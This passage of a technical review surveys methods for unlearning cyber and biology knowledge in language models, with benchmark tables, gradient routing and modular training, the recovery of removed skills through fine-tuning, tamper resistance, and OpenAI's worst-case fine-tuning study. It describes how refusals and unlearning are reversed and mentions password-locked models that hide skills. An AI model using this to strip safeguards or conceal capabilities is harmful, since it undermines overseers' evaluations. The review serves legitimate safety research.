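| | RMU | 35.7 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| | PDU | 27.8 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| | REX | 26.3 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | none | 50.8 | 74.3 | 71.4 |
| | RMU | 26.8 | 72.6 | 65.4 |
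| | PDU | 25.1 | 73.7 | 69.8 |
| | REX | 29.4 | 71.9 | 53.6 |

In the best results, on Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, PDU removed nearly all the measurable cyber knowledge and lowered the score on each general test by less than 2 points. It did much worse on Qwen3.5, so a developer couldn't assume in advance that it would work.

Five of the nine methods broke all three models when Jin and colleagues used them on cyber text. One of the five, gradient difference, trains a model to predict hacking text badly and ordinary text well. Afterwards, Qwen3.5 still scored 78.6% on MMLU, but its GSM8K score had fallen from 85.8% to zero. Choosing among four options, as on MMLU, is evidently much easier than writing out a chain of reasoning, as on GSM8K, and a model can keep most of its ability to do the former after losing the ability to write out reasoning, which programming requires.

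Cyber knowledge also seems harder to remove than biology knowledge without damaging other skills. Gemma 4 scored 40.5% on GSM8K after gradient difference removed nearly all of its biology knowledge, but 0% after the same method removed its cyber knowledge. Hacking text may have more in common with step-by-step reasoning. The difference could also come from the training texts, since the cyber and biology collections differ in size and style.

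Jin and colleagues measured general ability with GSM8K, three multiple-choice tests and an instruction-following test. Li and colleagues used MMLU and a conversation test. None of these is a programming test, so the results can't show whether a model that has unlearned hacking still fixes bugs as well as before.

### Why the questions say little about attacks

Models' scores on the WMDP cyber questions have barely moved, even though models have become much better at hacking. In the 2024 paper, Mixtral scored 52.0% and GPT-4, the strongest model tested, scored 55.3%. The three recent models scored between 50.8% and 58.9%, and Gemma 4 scored lower than Mixtral. The recent models are fairly small, and Jin and colleagues may have asked the questions slightly differently. But a 2026 model does no better on this test than a model from before the first cyber ranges, so the test can't be measuring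 much of what the ranges measure.

Some of the questions have nothing to do with attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 of them, of which human raters judged 20 to be harmless. One asks for the command that changes a file's permissions. A model that forgot only the dangerous material would therefore score above 25%. If it started at 58%, guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and did as well as before on the others, it would score:

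(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 = 30%

The same calculation for Gemma 4 gives 29%. PDU brought the model down to 25.1%, so it probably also lost some harmless knowledge that any system administrator needs.

Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine the knowledge it has. A bigger problem for separating cyber skill from general problem-solving is that a capable model with a low score may look up or work out the removed information.

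Scrambling might also remove more skill than the questions suggest. A model that produces gibberish whenever it meets hacking text would presumably fail at a long attack, because its own notes and the computer's output would contain such text. It might fail in the same way at fixing a memory error, where much of the vocabulary is the same. A developer could test this by running the original and edited models on CyberGym and on a set of ordinary bug repairs.

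### Training a skill into weights that a developer can delete

In ordinary training, every passage can change every weight, so a model's knowledge of hacking ends up spread through the network and mixed with its other knowledge. RMU is applied after training, so it has to target hacking knowledge that is already mixed in. The alternative is to control during training which weights will store that knowledge.

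Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a method called Expand, Route, Ablate. The developer first adds extra neurons to the model. During training, every passage runs through the whole model, but when a passage is labeled as covering the unwanted subject, a mask blocks or weakens the changes that passage would make to the original neurons, so most of the learning from it happens in the extra ones. After training, the developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly trains the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

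Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed how the mask works and called the result selective gradient masking. They set aside a small part of each layer as deletable. In one experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 other hidden units. The training then treats text in three ways:

| Label on the text | Weights the model uses to read it | Weights it can change |
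|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Deletable ones only |
| Ordinary | All except the deletable ones | Permanent ones only |
| None | All | All |

Suppose the unwanted subject is hacking. When the model trains on a labelled account of an exploit, the software calculates changes to all the weights as usual, then sets the changes to the permanent weights to zero. When the model trains on a page labelled as cookery, it predicts the text with the deletable weights switched off, so it can't learn to depend on them. The model trains normally on an unlabelled forum post. After training, the developer sets all the deletable weights to zero.

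Cloud and colleagues' earlier method blocks the training signal at the neurons' outputs. This also disturbs the changes to other weights and lets some of the unwanted knowledge through. Shilov and colleagues block only the final changes to the weights, which in their tests removed more of the unwanted knowledge and did less harm to the rest.

### Incomplete labels and the cost to general performance

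These methods are attractive because they still work when many of the unwanted passages are unlabelled. If every one were labelled, the developer could simply leave them out of the training data. Once the deletable weights have learned about a subject from labelled passages, they help to predict unlabelled passages on the same subject, so the permanent weights have less left to learn from those passages. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

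Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a very small model trained on children's stories, with stories about trees and forests as the unwanted subject. Gradient routing removed the subject better than filtering did whenever some of those stories lacked a label, but filtering was more robust when all of them were labeled. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, more so as they routed more text.

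In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons severely damaged the model at first. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of ordinary training and tried to restore the virology knowledge with two papers. The loss was still 0.18 higher than the original model's on virology but only 0.03 higher on web pages, so some separation survived.

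Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks into the permanent weights. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but the model's final Spanish ability only matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leak of 0.7%. With filtering, the leak would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any passage the filter misses. The leak shrank as they scaled the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

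A later experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using the site's own topic labels. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either a filter that dropped biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. It also kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but the model needed 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

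That is a fairly modest drawback for a developer. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, and even the Wikipedia model was far too small for a test of dangerous skills. The experiments with stories also dropped labels at random, whereas a classifier for hacking text would more likely miss particular kinds of text, such as security patches that look like ordinary code changes. If the labelled examples contained nothing similar, absorption might not help much.

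### Larger models and cyber text

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used a related method, GRAM, on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, a passage on cybersecurity always changes the cybersecurity module but changes the rest of the model only about half the time. A developer can then switch any module off for the public and leave it on for approved users, without training two models.

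With complete labels, GRAM did about as well as filtering, and its performance on general text was close to that of an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues then removed half the labels from the training data of a model with 800 million parameters. They report what fraction of an ordinary model's training would be enough to predict the unwanted text as well as the filtered or GRAM-trained model does. Averaged over the subjects, this fraction was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. A fraction of zero isn't realistic, because a model that can predict ordinary English can also predict a lot of any technical paper.

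The cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers, including some on networking and operating systems. The general data contained 60 times as much program code, and any exploits in that code would have gone into the permanent weights. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep what it learns from research papers in a removable module. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so the experiment did not directly test hacking or debugging.

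Jin and colleagues' REX applies the same idea to an already trained model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each have many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. REX finds the experts that are used more for hacking text than for general text, and adds copies of eight of them to every layer. It then weakens the originals and trains the model further. Training on hacking text changes only the copies, while training on general text changes only the original experts and runs without using the copies. Finally, REX deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

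On Qwen3.5, the cleaned model scored 46.5% on the cyber questions with the copies in place and 28.2% without them, so the copies held much of the knowledge. Removing the copies lowered the MMLU score by less than a point. The original model had scored 57.6% on the cyber questions, so the full version for approved users, which keeps the copies, also lost some accuracy on them. REX kept its low scores through ordinary fine-tuning better than the other methods did.

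The results for Gemma 4 are less encouraging. Deleting the copies lowered scores on the cyber questions and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 9.5 points each, so the copies must have contributed to both skills. Later fine-tuning brought the GSM8K score back to 69.9%, close to the 72.2% of an unedited model with the same fine-tuning.

### When debugging and exploitation share a circuit

A circuit is a group of weights that together do one job inside a model. If a program copies a customer's name without checking its length, a programmer fixing the bug and an attacker exploiting it both have to track how long the name is and where it goes. If a model does this tracking with a single circuit, removing that circuit would impair both skills.

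RMU would leave the circuit that follows a name through a program in place, but scramble its inputs when the text resembled hacking and not when it resembled Wikipedia. Whether the model could follow the name would then depend on how the task looked, and a bug report about a memory error somewhat resembles both kinds of text.

With gradient routing, no choice of labels would leave the length-tracking circuit available to programmers but not to attackers. If the developer labelled debugging text as ordinary, the model would have to learn to track lengths in its permanent weights, and an attacker could still use the circuit after the deletion. If the developer left debugging text unlabelled, absorption might pull some of the debugging skill into the deletable weights alongside the exploits. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California", the part of the model they chose also came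 to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Exploits could draw in memory debugging in the same way, and deleting them would then make the model a worse debugger.

Cloud and colleagues, who develop methods for removing capabilities, write that removing one may necessarily harm others entangled with it. They hope only for a better trade-off between removing the unwanted capability and keeping the rest. Roland and colleagues, who also develop such methods, think no method may be able to separate two capabilities cleanly when they overlap heavily.

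It is hard to tell from this research how large the overlap is inside real models. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) comes closest to examining it. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The study identified the features most closely linked to hacking text in a small Gemma model and measured how much suppressing 10, 50 or 100 of them lowered the score on the cyber questions. However, it used Wikipedia as the ordinary text for comparison, so a feature that responds to any program code could look like a hacking feature. To find shared circuits, researchers would have to compare the features active when a model repairs a flaw with those active when it exploits the same flaw, then suppress each group and see which task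 gets worse.

After REX training, the new experts received 65 to 76% of the routing for biology text but only 35 to 47% for cyber text. Jin and colleagues point out that they had less cyber text and so trained on it for a shorter time. But the gap may also be indirect evidence that much of the work of reading hacking text is reading code, which the original experts kept doing.

A shared circuit would limit what a developer could remove, but removal would still have some use. If a model's knowledge of how to defeat memory defences sits in separate weights, deleting those weights could stop the model from taking over a hardened browser, even though it still tracks lengths well. The model would still find the missing check and could exploit it on an old system without those defences.

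## What further fine-tuning brings back

Anyone can train a model further once its weights are public, so a low hacking score on the day of release matters less than the score after someone has tried hard to raise it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open model should include the kinds of fine-tuning a malicious user could manage. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta reportedly released Llama 2 and Llama 3 without such tests.

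Recovery matters less when the weights stay on the developer's servers, because most users can then only send prompts. Thieves could still steal the weights. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, training a private copy on a customer's examples, but they keep control of that copy. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes an unlearning method, K-FADE, whose effect doesn't survive full fine-tuning. However, the developer can save the change that K-FADE made to the weights and reapply it to the customer's copy, though not to a copy on someone else's computer. Reapplying the change preserved the effect in tests on the WMDP questions.

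### What it costs to bring a skill back

Researchers measure how many examples, how many training steps (updates to the weights) and how much computing power recovery takes. Any of the three can be the main obstacle. In biology it may be the examples, because experts have to write them. With a very large model it may be the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, while most experiments on recovery use models with 8 billion or fewer. Still, recovery usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number used to train them.

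To judge whether the skill was still in the weights, we can compare this cost with that of teaching a similar model that never had it:

recovery ratio = cost of bringing the skill back / cost of teaching it to a model that never had it

Suppose an edited model needs 50 fine-tuning examples to reach 60% on a hacking test, and a model that has never read about hacking needs 5,000. The ratio is 0.01, so the edited model must have kept nearly all of its hacking knowledge. If it needed 4,500 examples, the ratio would be 0.9, and the edit would have removed almost all of that knowledge.

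A ratio near 1 is the best that removal can achieve, but it doesn't make a model safe. If both models need only 500 examples to learn the skill, the ratio is still 1, and a hobbyist could teach either of them. This is a real possibility for hacking, since Qwen3-32B solved almost 50% more contest puzzles after training on just 486 recorded attempts.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge returned

Training a second model without the skill is expensive, so most studies don't calculate this ratio. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper check that needs no second model. They fine-tuned unlearned models on text that had almost nothing to do with the forgotten subject. If the knowledge came back, it must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

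Łucki and colleagues started with a Zephyr-7B model trained with RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on an unwanted subject. RMU had lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples raised the score to 61.6%, reversing 92% of the drop, and hardly changed the model's general knowledge. The researchers also got the score back to 64.7% without changing any weights, by altering the activations while the model ran.

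The researchers compared RMU with ordinary refusal training on the same subject. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples reversed about 80% of the drop that refusal training had caused, so RMU was, if anything, easier to undo. This weakens the case for unlearning, since the reason for removing a skill was that refusals are too easy to reverse. A third method, NPO, was more resistant, with about two thirds of the drop reversed, but it had already lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points.

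Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with biology. They limited each fine-tuning attack to 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows five of the methods. "Tampering" means changing the model's weights or activations, and fine-tuning was the most effective form of it. MT-Bench tests long written answers. All scores are percentages of the maximum, and guessing would score 25% on the biology questions.

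| Method | Biology questions | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 68 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 76 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 12 |

Circuit breaking looked best before the tampering attacks, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines forgetting with general usefulness, where 1 is ideal. The attacks reversed about nine tenths of its effect. For six of the eight methods, a single training step brought back more than 25 points.

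These results come from testing one fairly small model, Zephyr, on written biology questions. Łucki and colleagues focused on biology because Zephyr had less cyber knowledge to lose, which made its cyber results noisier. There is also less evidence about practical skill, and none of these experiments tested whether it comes back more slowly. It might, because answering a question may take only one recovered fact, whereas a working exploit requires many pieces of knowledge and the ability to combine them.

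### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

TAR, in the last row of the table, is a tamper-resistant training method from 2024. During training, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks, measures how much of the unwanted skill they restore, and adjusts the weights so that the same attacks would restore less of it.

The model did resist in Che and colleagues' tests, where only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But its MT-Bench score fell from 78% to 12%, and it often struggled to write fluently. It would be useless as a programming assistant, so its resistance is weak evidence that a developer can separate the two skills. With RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal handling of harmful text, the model stayed useful, but fine-tuning brought the knowledge back.

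*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) finds that other methods meant to survive tampering also suffer major losses in efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks. Researchers had proposed dozens of defences by the time of *TamperBench* (2026), which provides a standard set of attacks for testing them.

A standard set is useful because a defence can look strong against one attack for uninteresting reasons. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a clear example with a small classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The experiment wipes one layer of the classifier, so that it gives the same answer for every story. It then produces 14 versions that differ only in the scale of a layer that feeds the wiped one. All 14 give identical answers, and the wiped layer's output contains no information about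 the topic in any of them.

The attacker may retrain only the wiped layer. Its input is proportional to the scale s of the layer before it. That input affects both the size of the update and how much the update changes the output, so for the first training step:

change in output ∝ s²

At a scale of 0.5, the first fine-tuning step has a quarter of its usual effect, and at 0.05 it has 1/400 of that effect. At zero, this attack recovers nothing. Yet the versions that resist it have lost no more information than the one at full scale, and the scaling might not slow down an attacker who could change the other layers too. Evidence that recovery takes a lot of effort is convincing only if researchers have tried several attacks and report the successful one that took the least effort.

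### Same answers, different weights

Models with deliberately hidden skills help researchers study what tests miss, because the researchers already know which skills are there. Che and colleagues mention password-locked models, which perform badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, created another kind, whose answers gave almost no sign of the hidden skill.

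Researchers trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text. By the end, the two behaved almost identically, so the bilingual model was about as bad at Korean as a model that had not been trained on it.

When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the one that used to know it learned much faster. Likewise, among models that could add and subtract, those whose multiplication and division had been suppressed learned these skills much faster than those that had never had them. Before the fine-tuning, the models' answers gave almost no sign of which ones had the skill. A low score on a hacking test similarly leaves doubt about whether the skill is absent, since the developer may have hidden it on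 purpose or suppressed it by accident while trying to remove it.

Better prompting can settle some of this doubt, but much less than fine-tuning can. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the best prompt attack raised the circuit-broken model's score by 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. They also compared the attacks on 65 models taken from different stages of unlearning. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of them, and AISI's own secret prompt attacks on 60.

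Developers have a reason to test a model by fine-tuning it even if they will never publish its weights, because a clever prompt may later uncover the same skills that fine-tuning does. If thorough fine-tuning finds nothing, prompts probably won't either, although TAR shows that a few short attacks can find nothing on a model with other serious problems.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

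Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. It later learned Korean at close to the same speed as the English-only model, a recovery ratio near 1. The bilingual model already had Korean in its weights, and imitation training only suppressed its Korean output. The randomly initialized model started with no Korean and could learn little of it from a teacher that produced none.

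A developer who already had an English-only model wouldn't need to do any of this, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with teachers that had been through ordinary unlearning, including RMU. Models distilled from these teachers still relearned the removed skill much more slowly than the teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The results depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject, left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62% and 6.8%. Distillation made the unlearning harder to reverse with both methods, but helped less with RMU.

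Training a new model from random weights costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets each weight like this:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

Here α controls how much of the old model is destroyed, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. A higher α destroys more of the hidden skill but makes this repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the computing that retraining took. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

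After the tests with languages and arithmetic, Lee and colleagues used UNDO on Gemma-2-2B with the WMDP biology and cyber questions, and tried seven ways of bringing the knowledge back. UNDO slowed relearning on both subjects, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods struck a similar balance between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining; a large developer could use more.

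Distillation might work well for removing the specialised part of hacking, since a student model can't copy exploits that its teacher never produces. But a teacher that repairs memory errors well would still pass on much of the skill of finding flaws.

Developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so unlearning before distilling would add little to the cost of those models. For the largest model in a family, they would have to pay for much of the training twice.

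### OpenAI's worst-case study

A very determined attacker would try not only to restore lost knowledge but also to make the model as good at hacking as possible. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget of over a million dollars. Such an attacker could give the model a lot of further training but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

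Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little effect on general scores. For the cyber version, they also trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles. Some came from school and university contests, and others had no assigned level. The puzzles covered cryptography, reverse engineering, exploitation, forensics and web applications. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web, except for sites where the researchers had found solutions.

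They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test. A puzzle counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

The training appeared to help slightly on the professional puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model a few months earlier, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. No model completed any of the networks unaided. The paper implies that hints helped, but the model card reports no successes even with them.

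Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 in both biology and cyber, but compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba only in biology. The study therefore can't show whether gpt-oss was a better starting point for hackers than the open models they could already download.

Other approaches did no better. Training the model to imitate successful attempts by a stronger internal model didn't help, and neither did having it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these raised the score by more than 4 points. Wallace and colleagues also estimated what simple repetition would achieve, with a formula that allows for attempts that fail in similar ways:

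share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α (unrelated to the α in UNDO) is below 1 when repeated attempts resemble one another. For example, if p is 10% and α is 0.5, 100 attempts solve 65% of the puzzles, while 100 independent attempts would solve nearly all of them. The researchers estimated from the measured scores that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably wouldn't.

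OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. An internal advisory group then concluded that the fine-tuned model remained below the company's "High" threshold for cyber risk.

### Why the gain was so small

The further training may have added little because OpenAI had already brought out most of gpt-oss's ability through extensive reinforcement learning on general tasks before release. Removing refusals accounted for a large part of the improvement in biology, but it couldn't raise the cyber scores because the original model never refused those tests. Browsing rarely helped either. The trained model didn't try to browse on 74% of tasks, and found something useful on only 4%.

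Qwen3-32B gained more from hacking practice, which is consistent with this. It may have gained more because it had less training in working through long tasks and had more skill left to draw out. This comparison is very rough because the tests differed.

The model may also have been too weak in general. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints and gave up too early on promising ideas. Training on hacking puzzles could in principle have taught it to avoid those mistakes, but it had already practised similar skills at length. I think general weakness is the more important explanation, because it also explains why every model scored zero on the networks.

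If that is right, the study gives little reassurance about later models. Training that fixes those failures would make any model better at programming and raise the limit on how well it can hack. Models have since completed much longer simulated attacks than these. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" threshold if progress continues.

The attack could also have been stronger. Their training set was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and didn't pretrain the model further on hacking text. A small gain from this training is reasonable evidence that 264 puzzles weren't enough, but weaker evidence about what a larger programme could do.

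The study also doesn't measure recovery, because neither document reports that OpenAI removed hacking text from the pretraining data. OpenAI did filter material on biological and other weapons, and it cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without the same cuts. Removing only half of the text about hacking might have just as little effect.

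### The test that is still missing

Reflection's Beam and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be natural subjects for a recovery test, because both developers removed cyber material before publishing the weights. Apparently, no one has published an experiment that fine-tunes either model on hacking and measures which hacking skills return.

Moonshot could run the most informative test, because it has both versions of K3.1 Pro. It would give both the same further training and record how many examples, steps and hours of computing the released version needed to match the other version's original score. The test would need more and harder tasks than Moonshot's existing one, on which the two versions' scores may differ by only two tasks.

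This would still leave out a model that never had the skill, because Moonshot AI built both versions on Kimi K3, which had already learned from security data. A developer could instead calculate the recovery ratio from two smaller models, one trained from the start without hacking text and the other trained with it and then put through unlearning.

Some copies of the model should be trained further on programming instead of hacking. If their exploitation scores rose nearly as much as those of the copies trained on hacking, an attacker could bring the skill back without hacking examples, and a developer could do so by accident in the next round of ordinary training.

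The researchers would need to try reinforcement learning as well as imitation. They should repeat the general programming tests afterwards, because an attacker gains less from a model that has relearned exploitation but can no longer carry out a long task.
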